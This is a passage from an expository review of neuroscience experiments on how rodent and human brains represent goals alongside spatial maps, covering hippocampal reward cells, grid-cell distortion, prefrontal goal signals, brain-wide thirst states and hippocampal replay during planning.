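In *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, Gauthier and Tank (2018) moved the reward. Their mice ran along a virtual track and received water at one of two points, which alternated in blocks. The experimenters used a microscope to record thousands of neurons in CA1 and the subiculum. Of the cells that had a place field under both arrangements, most had it in the same part of the track each time or in an apparently random new location. But 4.2% of the cells with a field under both arrangements, or 0.8% of all recorded cells, were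 active near the reward wherever it was.

Other mice alternated between two tracks that looked different. Place cells usually remap in a new environment, so where a cell fires in one environment is a poor guide to where it fires in another. Most cells remapped between the tracks, but the cells that marked the reward on one track also marked it on the other if they had a field there. Gauthier and Tank concluded that the hippocampus contains a dedicated pool of reward cells. Some of these cells fired before the water arrived, so they could not simply have been responding to it.

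A dedicated pool of cells would be a simple way to represent the goal separately. Other brain regions could find the goal from the activity of the same few cells in every environment, even as the rest of the map changed.

Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, found a much larger effect and no dedicated pool. Eleven mice ran along a 450 cm virtual track with an unmarked 50 cm reward zone, where they had to lick to get sugar water. Over 14 days the experimenters moved the zone seven times, each time after 30 laps, and one move coincided with a switch to a new track.

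When the reward zone moved within the same track, about 21% of place cells kept their position on the track. Across all seven moves, about 16% kept their position relative to the reward. For example, one of these reward-relative cells might fire a metre before the zone, and still fire a metre before it after the zone moved 120 cm further on. Gauthier and Tank had looked for cells that fired close to the reward, but Sosa and colleagues found reward-relative cells that fired along almost the whole track. The cells fired in a sequence that ran from one reward to the next. Their share of place cells grew from 13.7% at the first move to 19.4% at the last.

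On the new track, the share of cells that kept their track position fell to 8.4%, while the share of reward-relative cells did not fall. This supports the idea that the hippocampus separately tracks position in the environment and position relative to the goal. But the separation is between patterns of activity, not types of cell, because cells moved in and out of both groups from day to day, and a single cell's two fields could shift independently.

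Running speed complicates the result, because mice slow down as they approach a reward. Sosa and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each cell's activity from its position, speed, licking and other variables. Among the reward-relative cells that the model fitted well, position relative to the reward was the best predictor for 33%, and speed was the best for 21%. About 9% of all place cells were reward-relative cells that the model fitted well and for which position relative to the reward was the best or second-best predictor. This estimate is more cautious than 16%, but it is still many more cells than Gauthier and Tank found.

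An SR of places has trouble explaining these cells. The mice ran through the same places in the same order wherever the reward was, so the SR would change only because they slowed down in different spots. After the reward moved, the reward-relative cells typically switched to their new pattern about two laps before the mice changed where they licked, whereas behaviour should change first if habits drive the map. Licking is only one sign of what a mouse has learned, but the order suggests that a signal about the goal reached the hippocampus before the new habit had formed.

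### Grid cells near remembered rewards

In 2019, two teams showed that rewards distort the lattice of grid cells, even though its regularity might suggest that these cells are the most neutral part of the system. Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain’s Map of the World* (2019) describes both experiments.

Charlotte Boccara, Jozsef Csicsvari and colleagues recorded from rats that searched a board with holes in it. The rats first explored the board without rewards, then learned where three rewards were, and finally explored it without rewards again. After training, the grid cells' firing spots had moved towards the places where the rewards had been, and the spots that started closest had moved furthest. While the rats were learning, their brains seemed to switch back and forth between the old map and the new one.

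The distortion lasted overnight. Place cells also shifted towards the rewards, but Medical Xpress (2019) reports that they had reset by the next day. Csicsvari called this a paradox, because the grid cells retained the reward locations and the place cells didn't. Boccara suggested that the grid cells might signal to place cells which areas matter, and that the place cells then map those areas in finer detail.

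In the other experiment, Lisa Giocomo's team compared rats searching for scattered food with the same rats after they had learned that one spot sometimes held a large reward. The firing spots moved closer together around the reward, and the whole lattice rotated. According to *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps* (2019), the change made the rat's position near the reward easier to decode. Something similar may happen in people, since *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* reports that grid-like brain signals changed when participants searched for a goal in a space of concepts.

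The neuroscientist Loren Frank, who took part in neither rat experiment, told Nautilus that it is a mistake to think the brain has a "pure" representation of space, free of relevance or reward. The recordings support him, but a distorted map can still be useful for other goals. Tourist maps often enlarge the city centre, and people still use them to find their way to the suburbs. A planner needs, above all, a record of which places connect, and neither experiment showed that the rats had lost it. The more serious difficulty is that the grid was still distorted after the rewards had gone. A brain region that had learned to read position from the old grid would get the rat's position wrong unless it adjusted too.

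### Hunger, thirst and goals in people

Changing what an animal needs is a cleaner test than moving a reward, because it changes the goal without changing the world. In 2009, Pamela Kennedy and Matthew Shapiro recorded from the same hippocampal cells while rats were hungry and while they were thirsty. When the rats had to use their current need to decide which remembered goal to go to, many cells fired differently in the two states, even when the rats were in the same places. When the rats foraged at random, hunger and thirst made little difference to the cells' firing.

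Hippocampal firing therefore reflects the animal's need when the animal has to use that need to choose between memories. The hippocampus doesn't simply mix the need into everything it encodes. This supports Crivelli-Decker and colleagues' doubts about recordings of random foraging.

In 2023, Paul Muhle-Karbe and colleagues scanned the brains of people moving through four connected rooms on a screen, visiting two goals in succession. The hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex both showed a map-like pattern, but it was compressed, so that current goal locations had more similar activity than the layout alone would predict. The compression was related to how successfully people learned the task.

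This could mean that goals change the map itself, but Muhle-Karbe and colleagues reproduced the effect with a model in which the brain represents the current place and the intended place at the same time, using the same code. Someone in the first goal room who is thinking about the second would then produce a blend of the two rooms' patterns, as would someone in the second room thinking about the first. The two blends would look alike even if the underlying map hadn't changed, so brain scans cannot easily distinguish the two explanations.

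### Why the recordings disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments changed different things. Duvelle and colleagues changed a goal's value, while Gauthier and Tank and Sosa and colleagues changed its location. O'Keefe and Nadel's map includes the locations of food, so it has to change when food moves but not when there is more of it in the same place. Place cells could therefore track a reward's location without tracking its value.

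O'Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, defend this kind of map in a review of several dozen experiments. They argue that when a hippocampal cell appears to respond to a smell, an object or a reward, it is nearly always responding to that thing in a particular place. Many experimenters missed this because they presented the thing in only one location. The reward cells are hard to fit into this argument, and the review's own table lists Gauthier and Tank's result as independent of location. O'Keefe and Krupic wrote before Sosa and colleagues found reward-relative cells along most of the track.

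Even experiments that moved a goal have produced conflicting results. The review includes one from 1989 in which the fields of most place cells moved to the only place on a platform that still offered water, and another in which the fields stayed put when the goal in a plus-shaped maze changed. Duvelle and colleagues think differences between tasks explain much of this conflict. Fields tend to gather at a goal when animals run the same route repeatedly and receive the reward at the goal, particularly if the goal is new. They are less likely to gather there when there are many routes, when the animal alternates between seeking the goal and foraging, or when it eats somewhere else. Sosa and colleagues add that uncertain rewards may strengthen the effect, and that it may fade after very long training.

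Place cells often fire more when the animal crosses their field in one direction than in the other, and O'Keefe and Krupic cite evidence that this preference is stronger when rats head for a goal than when they forage. So if a goal moves and the rat now crosses a field from the other side, the cell may change its firing without encoding the goal. Virtual tracks avoid this problem because the mouse always runs the same way. But they may also make reward-relative cells easier to find, because "a metre before the reward" is a single place on a one-way track, whereas in an open arena it could be anywhere on a circle around the goal.

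Results can also depend on where in CA1 the experimenters record. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* compared its dorsal and intermediate parts in mice that learned several reward locations over multiple days. In the dorsal part, more cells became active as the mice approached a reward, but different cells did so for different locations. In the intermediate part, the same cells anticipated several locations. A researcher recording in CA1 could therefore find either a dedicated pool of reward cells or a changing one.

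Some of the remaining differences come from definitions. Gauthier and Tank's 4.2% is a share of cells with a field under both arrangements, whereas Sosa and colleagues' 16% is a share of cells with a field under at least one. Sosa and colleagues could not classify another 31% of their place cells, so a cell that didn't follow the reward was not necessarily part of a stable map. Duvelle and colleagues counted a cell as encoding value only if it did so in most of its recordings, often across several days. Many of Sosa and colleagues' reward-relative cells might have failed a similar test, because they dropped out of the group from one day to the next. Yet as a population, these cells signalled position relative to the reward on every day that the reward moved.

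### How mixed cells can give a clean signal

A single cell whose firing depends on both position and goal is ambiguous, but two such cells may not be. Suppose an animal is *x* metres along a track, and *g* is 0 when it wants food and 1 when it wants water. Two cells fire at these rates:

*A* = 10 + 2*x* + 3*g*

*B* = 10 + 2*x* − 3*g*

If cell *A* fires 17 times per second, the animal could be 2 metres along and want water, or 3.5 metres along and want food. If cell *B* fires 11 times per second at the same moment, only the first possibility remains. Adding the two rates cancels the goal and gives the position, since *x* = (*A* + *B* − 20)/4. Subtracting them cancels the position and gives the goal, since *g* = (*A* − *B*)/6. A brain region receiving input from both cells could do either calculation with fixed connections, even though each cell's rate depends on both position and goal.

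Hundreds of cells can together represent position and goal separately even if each cell is noisy. Golipour and colleagues found an example in CA1, where the goal was represented along a separate dimension of the cells' activity. The maps for different goals stayed aligned, so a brain region that had learned to read position under one goal could still do so under another.

A fixed reader can't cancel out every kind of mixing. Suppose the goal reversed the way cell *B* responded to position, so that it fired at 10 + 2*x* when the animal wanted food and at 10 − 2*x* when it wanted water. The sum that gave the position under one goal would not give it under the other, and the reader would need information about the goal to work out the position. Random remapping causes the same problem on a larger scale. The number of cells that change when the goal changes is therefore a poor measure of separation.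 It matters more whether a fixed reader can cancel out the changes.

Sosa and colleagues tested this with a decoder, a program that estimates position from neural activity. They trained it to estimate a mouse's position relative to the reward, using activity recorded before the reward moved, then applied it unchanged to activity recorded afterwards. The decoder still worked with the reward-relative cells, from about a metre before the reward zone to a metre and a half beyond its start, but failed with the cells that kept firing at the same place on the track.

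Another brain region could locate the reward zone by combining the signals from both groups. If the track-relative cells indicate that the mouse is at 150 cm and the reward-relative cells indicate that the zone starts 50 cm ahead, the zone must start at 200 cm. When the start of the zone moves to 320 cm, the track-relative signal at 150 cm stays the same and the reward-relative signal changes to 170 cm.

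Changing the goal in this code would be harder than reading it. To send the mouse to a different spot, an experimenter would have to shift the whole sequence of reward-relative cells by the same distance, and a list of those cells would be partly wrong within two days.

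## Recordings of goals in prefrontal cortex and beyond

The firing of some hippocampal cells follows the reward when it moves, so the hippocampus must receive information about the goal. The leading candidate for the source is the medial prefrontal cortex, which can influence CA1 through a thalamic relay, the nucleus reuniens. Golipour and colleagues recorded from all three regions in rats performing the same task, then silenced the relay.

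### A track with one movable goal

The rats ran back and forth along a two-metre track with ten water wells. Three of the wells gave water: one at each end and one in between. In each full cycle, a rat ran from one end to the other and back, stopping at the middle goal both ways. Each session had three blocks of 4 to 15 cycles. The first and third blocks had the same middle goal, and the second had a different one. The room was almost dark, the wells all had the same shape, and a rat had to lick the right well for about a second before water came, so it had to judge where the goal was. When the middle goal moved, the experimenters lit lamps under all ten wells and had water waiting at the new goal for one cycle. The rats chose correctly 86% of the time.

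The return to the first arrangement matters because hippocampal activity drifts over time, so any two blocks will differ somewhat. If drift were the only cause of these differences, the first block should resemble the second more than the third, but it resembled the third more.

Golipour and colleagues recorded 1,861 CA1 neurons in nine rats. Of the neurons with clear spatial tuning, 59% kept firing in the same places in all three blocks, 9% changed where they fired when the middle goal moved, and 32% were unstable even between the two blocks with the same goals. About 40% of the stable cells still responded to the change by firing faster or slower in their usual places, depending on the arrangement of the goals.

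These changes didn't make the rat's position harder to decode. A decoder that pooled all three blocks estimated it with an average error of 12.6 cm, compared with 12.7 cm for decoders trained on each block separately. A decoder trained on one block also worked in the others.

Golipour and colleagues looked for separate dimensions in the cells' joint activity to find out how the same cells could signal both the block and the rat's position. They recorded about 200 cells per session, so a dimension is a list of about 200 weights, one per cell. Multiplying each cell's firing rate by its weight and adding the results gives a single total. They searched for one list whose total changes with the block but hardly with the rat's position, and for other lists whose totals change with position but hardly with the block.

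Two such lists are at right angles if the products of their corresponding weights add up to zero. In the earlier example of cells *A* and *B*, the weights are 1 and 1 for position and 1 and −1 for the goal, so the products are 1 and −1, which add up to zero.

In CA1, the block dimension was nearly at right angles to the two main position dimensions. A decoder could identify the arrangement from the block dimension and position from the position dimensions, but it did little better than chance with the dimensions swapped. The block dimension, which reflected the goal, accounted for only 4.9% of the variation in activity, compared with 40.1% for the two position dimensions.

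The right angle could have arisen by chance. Two random lists of 200 weights nearly always lie within 10 degrees of a right angle, so the geometry would be much the same if each cell simply fired faster or slower by a random amount when the goal moved. The brain need not have arranged the code to separate goals from the map, though the rat's position can be read equally well either way.

### A signal for the block, not the next stop

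In other rats on the same track, Golipour and colleagues recorded 708 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 503 in the nucleus reuniens. With equal numbers of neurons, a decoder could identify the arrangement about as well from either region as from CA1, but it was much worse at estimating position, with errors of around 40 cm. In all three regions, the goal signal persisted while the rats stood still and licked, and it switched within one or two cycles when the middle goal moved.

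The signal doesn't mark where the rat is going next, although it looks like a goal stored in the prefrontal cortex and sent to a map in the hippocampus. Within a block, a rat heads for one end, then the middle, then the other end, and the signal stays the same throughout. When Golipour and colleagues tried to decode the next destination as a rat set off, they did no better than chance in either the prefrontal cortex or the nucleus reuniens. The signal is like knowing that the Sunday timetable applies, which rules out some trains but doesn't determine the traveller's destination.

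Each session also had only two arrangements, so it is unclear whether the activity varies systematically with the location of the middle goal or is an arbitrary label for each arrangement. If it varies systematically, an experimenter who wanted to write in well 6 as a new goal could estimate the activity for it from recordings for wells 4, 5 and 7. With arbitrary labels, the experimenter would have to wait until the rat had learned about well 6 and then record the activity.

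### Silencing the relay

For the causal test, Golipour and colleagues gave four rats a virus that made neurons in the nucleus reuniens produce a light-sensitive protein, so that blue light would suppress them. They recorded from CA1 while a laser delivered a quarter-second pulse every five seconds throughout the session.

| | Without laser | With laser |
|---|---|---|
| Goal arrangement decoded correctly from CA1 | 72.8% | 65.6% |
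| Place cells whose firing rate changed with the arrangement | 39.1% | 29.6% |
| Average error in decoded position | 10.9 cm | 11.9 cm |
| Rats' accuracy in the task | 89.5% | 86.5% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. With four rats, the experiment could have missed a small effect on position or accuracy, but the map clearly remained usable. Weakening the goal signal left the map largely intact, which meets half of the standard for causal separation.

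Silencing the relay removed only about a third of the decoder's advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time with two possible arrangements. The rest of the goal signal may reach CA1 by another route, or the light may have missed some of the neurons. Golipour and colleagues did not silence the prefrontal cortex itself, so its role as the source is still inferred from the anatomy and from the similar signals in the three regions.

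A more serious limitation is that the rats didn't seem to need the signal. In earlier work on the same maze, with somewhat different rules, rats learned and performed normally despite damage to the hippocampus, which contains CA1. Golipour and colleagues suggest that the signal helps the animal simulate upcoming routes, which would matter more in a complicated maze. In support, silencing the relay made CA1 activity before a run less likely to extend ahead to the middle goal.

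### The next destination in the orbitofrontal cortex

The same laboratory had already found a signal for the next destination in another region, the orbitofrontal cortex. In *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021) recorded between 68 and 328 neurons at a time in four rats. The rats ran on a similar track and had to alternate between two wells for water. After at least six correct choices in a row, the water moved to a new pair of wells.

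While a rat was at one well, the activity indicated that well. About a second before the rat left, the activity began to indicate the next well, and continued to do so throughout the run. It did not indicate the wells in between one after another, as a hippocampal sequence might. A decoder trained on correct runs identified the rat's destination as accurately when the rat was heading for the wrong well as when it was heading for the right one. The signal therefore followed the rat's own choice, even when that choice broke the experimenters' rule.

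Basu and colleagues then disturbed the signal by using light to make orbitofrontal neurons fire at the wrong times. Six seconds of pulses at the start of a run led to more errors on that run than the same pulses when the rat began to lick. The rats had mostly recovered by the next run, so they evidently still knew which wells gave water but had trouble settling on one or keeping it in mind. Temporarily inactivating the region with a drug also increased errors.

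The effect on behaviour makes this stronger evidence for a working goal signal than the CA1 result, but it is weaker evidence about the map, because a rat that loses track of its position will also go to the wrong well. Recording place cells during the pulses would help to show whether the rat had lost its goal or its position. The pulses also only disrupted the goal signal. To retarget the rat, an experimenter would have to impose the activity pattern for a different well, such as well 8, and see whether the rat ran there.

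Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, compared the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex with CA1 by recording from both at the same time in five rats as they learned new goals. Every day the rats had 40 trials to learn two new hidden food sites on a round board 150 cm across. The new sites were always more than 50 cm from those of the previous day. Before and after training, the rats explored the board for about 25 minutes without food.

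Some cells in both the orbitofrontal cortex and CA1 fired most strongly near the previous day's goals before training and near the new goals afterwards. This shift was more prominent in the orbitofrontal cortex, while CA1 activity was more specific to particular places. A decoder that used both regions tracked training progress more accurately than one that used either region alone. Li and colleagues interpret the two regions as complementary, which fits a steadier map in CA1 and a more changeable goal signal in the orbitofrontal cortex.

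Both regions had both kinds of signal, so the difference is one of degree. The method is also likely to produce some matches by chance. A cell counted as goal-related if its area of strongest firing overlapped at all with a 15 cm square around a goal, which is more likely for a cell with a broad field. Li and colleagues therefore also measured field size and the distance from each cell's peak to the goals. They left out periods when the rat was standing still, but a rat may also move differently near a place where it expects food.

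Brain scans of people also suggest that goals and world knowledge are mixed. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* compared brain activity with a model in which activation starts at the goal and spreads backwards through a map of which states lead to which. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex matched both the part of the model that represents the goal and the part that represents the value of nearby states, which depends on the map.

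### Progress towards any goal

On a straight track, a rat that seems to remember a destination may be remembering a direction or a route. Böhm and Lee (2020), in *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, designed a task to rule this out. Their rats had to remember one of several goal locations through a delay with distractions and reach it from different starting points by different routes. Earlier experiments had reported that prefrontal neurons hold a goal in memory through their firing rates, the order in which they fire, or their timing. Böhm and Lee looked for all three kinds of goal memory in a broad sample of prefrontal neurons and found none. The neurons responded similarly at locations that played the same role in the task.

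This result and the block signal both suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex represents how a task is organised more than where the animal is going. To study this organisation in detail, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained 13 mice on a 3 × 3 grid of locations. Four of the locations gave water in a fixed, repeating order, so the mice ran in a loop. They then chose a new set of four locations and kept the loop. Most of the mice eventually learned 40 such tasks.

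The mice learned that the four locations formed a loop. In a new task, once an experienced mouse had found the fourth location, it often took the shortest path back to the first, although it had never made that journey in that task. This happened more often than expected by chance, and more often than the mouse returned to the first location before finding the fourth. Mice in their first few tasks showed no such pattern.

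El-Gaby and colleagues recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of mice and found that 74% responded to the mouse's progress towards its next goal. One cell might fire when the mouse was halfway there, wherever the goal was and whether the journey took one step or four. Such a cell encodes a stage common to all journeys, rather than a particular goal or the layout of the maze.

Some of these cells also fired more on one leg of the loop than on the others. A cell might fire most on the second leg in one task and on the fourth in the next, so the pattern seemed arbitrary at first. El-Gaby and colleagues explain this by proposing that each cell's firing is timed from a particular event, such as getting water at location 1. In their account, cells linked to the same event form a ring, and activity travels round it as the mouse collects rewards.

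Suppose the water is at locations 1, 6, 3 and 8, in that order, and the mouse has just drunk at 6 after completing at least one loop. Activity in the ring for location 6 is just starting. Activity in the ring for location 1 is a quarter of the way round, because the mouse has collected one reward since it was there. It is halfway round the ring for 8 and three-quarters of the way round the ring for 3. The activity in the ring for 3 will complete its circuit next, and as it does, it biases the mouse towards location 3. Together, the rings hold the whole sequence of coming goals. For a new task, the rings only have to start in a different order, and no connections between neurons have to change.

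Several results support this model. Cells close together on the same ring also tended to be active together during sleep. A cell's activity predicted, sometimes tens of seconds ahead, whether the mouse would return to the event linked to that cell, even after accounting for the mouse's choices on the previous ten loops. But individual cells were far from precise. When El-Gaby and colleagues inferred a cell's event and delay from some tasks and tested them in another, the prediction held for 39% of the cells that distinguished between legs, versus 25% expected by chance.

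If the model is right, the brain stores the loop in its connections and the goals in its current activity. This kind of separation would suit retargeting, because an experimenter who could start the right rings in the right order could, in principle, give the mouse a new series of goals. Researchers have since built a planning network that uses codes of this kind.

However, the rings differ from a general-purpose planner in two ways. First, they suit a particular kind of task. The mice had plenty of time to build rings with four legs, averaging 335 trials on each of the first ten tasks, but a single errand doesn't have that structure. Second, the rings also store the places the mouse passes between rewards, so they can reproduce a route the mouse has already taken. On the first loop of a new task, the mouse still needs something like a map to find the water and work out how to get from one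 location to the next.

### Thirst and hunger across the brain

Even if frontal areas represent goals, other areas may too. In the human experiments in *The representation of abstract goals in working memory*, participants had to remember a picture's features and what to do with them. Patterns that represented the goal appeared first at the front of the brain and then further back, in areas that were already representing the picture.

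Bodily needs affect even more of the brain. In 2019, William Allen, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues published recordings of about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions of mice that were licking for water in response to an odour. The mice gradually lost interest as they drank. When they were thirsty, the odour set off activity that spread rapidly through the brain. Whether this happened depended on a brain-wide pattern of activity that differed between thirsty and sated mice.

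Allen and colleagues then used light to activate thirst-sensing neurons in a small area deep in the brains of sated mice. Activity across the brain returned to the thirsty pattern, and the mice began working for water again. This is closer to inserting a goal than anything in the navigation experiments, because stimulating a single group of cells changed what the mice wanted, and they could use what they had already learned to get it.

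But the mice had learned only one useful response to the odour, licking. Hull's formula of habit multiplied by drive would predict the same result, because thirst would amplify a policy the animal already had. The experiment shows that a need can switch behaviour on, but does not test whether the animal could plan a new way to meet that need.

In 2023, Ethan Richman and colleagues gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty a free choice between food and water at equal distances. A mouse would choose food many times in a row, then switch to water for a while at an unpredictable moment, rather than alternating or simply going for whatever it needed most. The activity of neurons in many parts of the brain reflected which goal the mouse was currently pursuing and predicted its future choices.

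Richman and colleagues modelled this as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for food and one for water. Random jolts occasionally push the ball over the ridge between them, and the landscape changes shape as the mouse eats or drinks. The model predicted how stimulating thirst neurons would affect the mice. In this account, the current goal is a state of the whole system, and no single region stores it.

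Movement makes such recordings harder to interpret. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, which covers 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of mice making decisions, reports activity related to upcoming movements almost everywhere. A thirsty mouse licks more and is probably more alert than a sated one, so some of the brain-wide effect of thirst may come from what the animal is doing. This is less of a problem for Richman and colleagues' comparison, because their mice worked for a reward in both states, although food and water were in different places.

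A widespread signal can also have a local source, and Allen and colleagues found one for thirst. Researchers who want to change a goal would therefore do better to look for the place that controls it than for all the places where they can detect it. But thirst has dedicated cells that evolved to monitor the body, and nobody has found an equivalent for the goal of reaching a well on a track, let alone a pharmacy.

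### Location signals outside the hippocampus

The map is not confined to one place either. The Transmitter's *Brain computes spatial location outside hippocampus* (2026) describes two preprints from September 2026. In one, researchers found spatial information throughout the brains of normal mice. In the other, some mice born without a hippocampus and most of the neocortex still learned and remembered their way through a complex maze.

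A team at University College London has been measuring how widespread location signals are. In *Spatial Navigation Engages a Distributed Neural Representation* (van Beest, Terry and colleagues, 2025), mice ran through a virtual corridor whose two halves looked and sounded the same. A neuron that responds only to a landmark should fire equally in both halves, so one that fires more in the first half must be using other information about where the mouse is. The experimenters also varied how far the mouse had to run to cover the same virtual distance, how visible the landmarks were and how loud the sounds were, which helped them separate the effects of position from those of movement and sensation.

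They recorded 15,694 neurons in 24 mice and checked which variables improved a statistical model of each neuron's activity. Position along the whole corridor improved the model for about 13% of neurons on average across brain areas, and for about 15% in the hippocampus. Running speed improved it for about half. A later poster with the same title, *Spatial Navigation Engages a Distributed Neural Representation*, reported over 20,000 neurons, 23% of which encoded position. The preference for one half of the corridor over the other was strongest in the primary motor cortex, the primary somatosensory cortex (which processes touch) and the midbrain. *Brainwide encoding of mixed navigational signals* (van Beest, 2026), which followed the poster, reported 20,777 neurons and found only modestly more spatial activity in the hippocampus than in other regions. Most regions, including the hippocampus,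 contained many neurons that responded to a mixture of position, movement, sensation and reward.

The jump from 13% to 23% suggests that the share depends heavily on the analysis. It is also unclear how much of this activity is about place. The mouse always runs the corridor in the same direction, so its position also reflects its progress towards the end, and some of these neurons may resemble El-Gaby and colleagues' progress cells. Planning requires knowing which places connect as well as where the animal is, and nothing in these recordings shows that the motor cortex or the midbrain stores those connections.

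The mice without a hippocampus challenge the standard view more directly. *Cognition with and without cortex* (Zheng, 2026) describes such mice exploring two mazes, one of which the experimenters could rearrange into many layouts. In earlier tests with that maze, each layout required nine correct turns in a row. The mutant mice took about three times as long as normal mice to find their first solution, but they came close to the best possible performance, learned later layouts faster and could still solve an old one after two months.

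These mice were born without a hippocampus, and other parts of their brains may have taken over its functions during development. The Transmitter notes that it is unclear whether normal mice use the same circuits to learn the maze. A mouse can also solve this kind of maze by learning which way to turn at each junction, as rats could in the mazes of the 1920s. To show that these mice have a map, an experimenter would have to move the reward to a place the mice had already visited and see whether they went straight there by a new route.

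## Recordings of hippocampal sequences during planning

An animal could have a map and a goal signal without searching the map for a way to the goal. It might act from habit or stored values, and use the map only to track its location. If the brain does search the map, its activity should sometimes represent places the animal has not yet reached. Place cells do fire for such places in two situations.

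*Replay* happens while the animal pauses or sleeps. Place cells with fields along a path fire in the order of that path. The whole sequence fits within about a tenth of a second, though a rat would need several seconds to run the path. Replay usually accompanies sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast electrical oscillation in the hippocampus. Replay can also follow routes the animal has never taken.

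*Theta sweeps* happen mainly while the animal is moving, when hippocampal activity rises and falls 6 to 12 times a second in a rhythm called theta. Within each cycle, activity typically runs from cells with fields at or just behind the animal to cells with fields ahead of it.

### How researchers decode a sequence

Researchers first measure each cell's average firing rate at every place while the animal runs about. They then take a very short stretch of activity, count each cell's spikes and work out which place best explains the counts. If cell *i* normally fires at rate *fᵢ*(*x*) at place *x*, and fires *nᵢ* spikes in a window of τ seconds, the probability of *x* is proportional to:

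exp(−τ Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)) × Π *fᵢ*(*x*)^*nᵢ*

Π means that the terms for all the cells are multiplied together. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently and that every place is equally likely beforehand.

Suppose cell A fires 20 times per second at the feeder and twice per second at the door, and cell B does the opposite. In a window of 20 milliseconds, A fires once and B doesn't fire. The two cells' rates add up to 22 per second at both places, so the exponential term is the same for each, and the feeder is 20/2 = 10 times as likely as the door. This is true even if the rat is at the door, in which case the decoder has detected activity that represents somewhere else.

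Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, moved such a window in steps of 5 milliseconds. They counted a burst of activity as a path only if the decoded place moved smoothly for at least 10 steps and ended at least 40 cm from where it began. Between 25% and 44% of the bursts in each session qualified, so their results describe a minority of what the cells did during pauses. This kind of decoder also outputs only places, so it can't show whether the brain is considering a place, remembering it or avoiding it.

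### Replay that runs to the goal

Pfeiffer and Foster's four rats searched a 2 × 2 metre arena with 36 identical wells for chocolate milk. The rats alternated between finding a randomly chosen well and returning to a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and had never been home before. The random wells did not repeat during the first 19 trials, so each trip home in those trials was a new combination of start and goal.

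Pfeiffer and Foster recorded 103 to 250 active cells per session and found 2,028 replayed paths. When a rat was away from home, these paths ended at the home well more often than at any other well, and when the home well changed location the next day, so did the bias. Time spent at the well could not explain this, because the paths did not end unusually often at wells where the rats had spent even longer. The paths also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, including in the first 19 trials.

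When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, replay followed that route instead, and the home well appeared in it less. In Golipour and colleagues' rats, CA1 activity before a run likewise extended ahead to the middle goal.

This looks like a search of the map for a route to the current goal, but an open arena is an easy test because a straight line always works well. Pfeiffer and Foster acknowledged that nobody knew whether replay could find the best path around barriers.

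### Replay that runs elsewhere

In 2019, Alyssa Carey and colleagues ran four rats in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. These locations stayed fixed, but the rats were short of food on some days and of water on others. The rats mostly chose whatever they lacked, but their replay shifted towards the other arm. This shift was already present while they rested before the first run of the day. In that rest period, replay shifted in the opposite direction to behaviour in 13 of 15 switches between hunger and thirst. The shift did not reverse as the rats gained experience during the session.

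This result doesn't rule out planning. A planner that replayed only the route to its goal would show the opposite pattern, but a planner might also replay the alternative in order to reject it. To test that, researchers have to relate replay to individual choices.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, studied four rats in an eight-arm maze. On each trial, a rat poked its nose into a home port, then waited 2 to 20 seconds at one of two central ports before choosing an arm. Only one arm gave a reward at its end. After the rat collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the goal moved without warning and the rat had to search again. The pauses gave the rat plenty of opportunity for replay before each choice.

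While the rats were searching for the new goal, the previous goal made up about 20% of their replay of distant arms before a choice, compared with the 12.5% expected if all eight arms were equally likely. Replay of the arm they had just visited was less common than expected, and replay of arms they hadn't visited for several trials was more common. They replayed the arm they were about to choose only slightly more often than expected, and some rats didn't show this difference. These patterns hardly changed once the rats had found the new goal and were returning to it reliably.

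Replay also did not predict mistakes. When a rat went to the wrong arm after finding the goal, it had replayed the arm it was about to visit at least as often as on correct trials. Replaying the previous goal did not change how likely a rat was to go there. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay maintains memories of places, particularly rewarding places and those the animal might otherwise forget.

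Gillespie and colleagues also explain Pfeiffer and Foster's result as memory upkeep. The home well had given many rewards, and in Gillespie and colleagues' own task, replay of the current goal increased consistently only after about five rewards there. Replay could match the rat's future route better than its past one because of a tendency not to replay the path just taken. This explanation is plausible for trips home, but it is harder to see why memory upkeep would make replay follow the rat's upcoming route when the rat was about to go elsewhere.

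The two tasks also demand different amounts of planning. Gillespie and colleagues' rats had trained for about three weeks, and all eight arms opened off the same central area. Once a rat remembered which arm to visit, it had almost no route to work out. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found signs of both functions in people. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths increased when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome, replay favoured paths they had recently visited less often.

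### Replay as the updating of stored values

In *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, Mattar and Daw (2018) offered a single explanation for planning, learning and memory consolidation. In their theory, the animal stores a value for each action in each place, as a model-free agent does, but it can update these values by recalling past experiences as well as by having new ones. *Exploring replay* (2025) describes each replayed step as an update to the stored value of one action, using the animal's knowledge of what that action leads to, so a sequence is a chain of these updates.

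The animal can't replay everything, so the theory ranks the possible updates by how much extra reward each would bring:

utility = gain × need

*Gain* is how much better the animal would do on each visit to a place because the update changes what it does there. *Need* is how many times the successor representation predicts the animal will visit that place, starting from where it is now.

Suppose a rat will reach a junction in two steps. It has stored a value of 5 for turning left and 4 for turning right, so it would go left. If replaying the right turn would raise its value to 8, the rat would go right and gain 8 − 5 = 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the need is 0.9² = 0.81, so the update is worth 3 × 0.81, or about 2.4. If replay would only raise the right turn's value from 4 to 4.5, the rat would still go left, and the update would be worth nothing even though it made the stored value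 more accurate.

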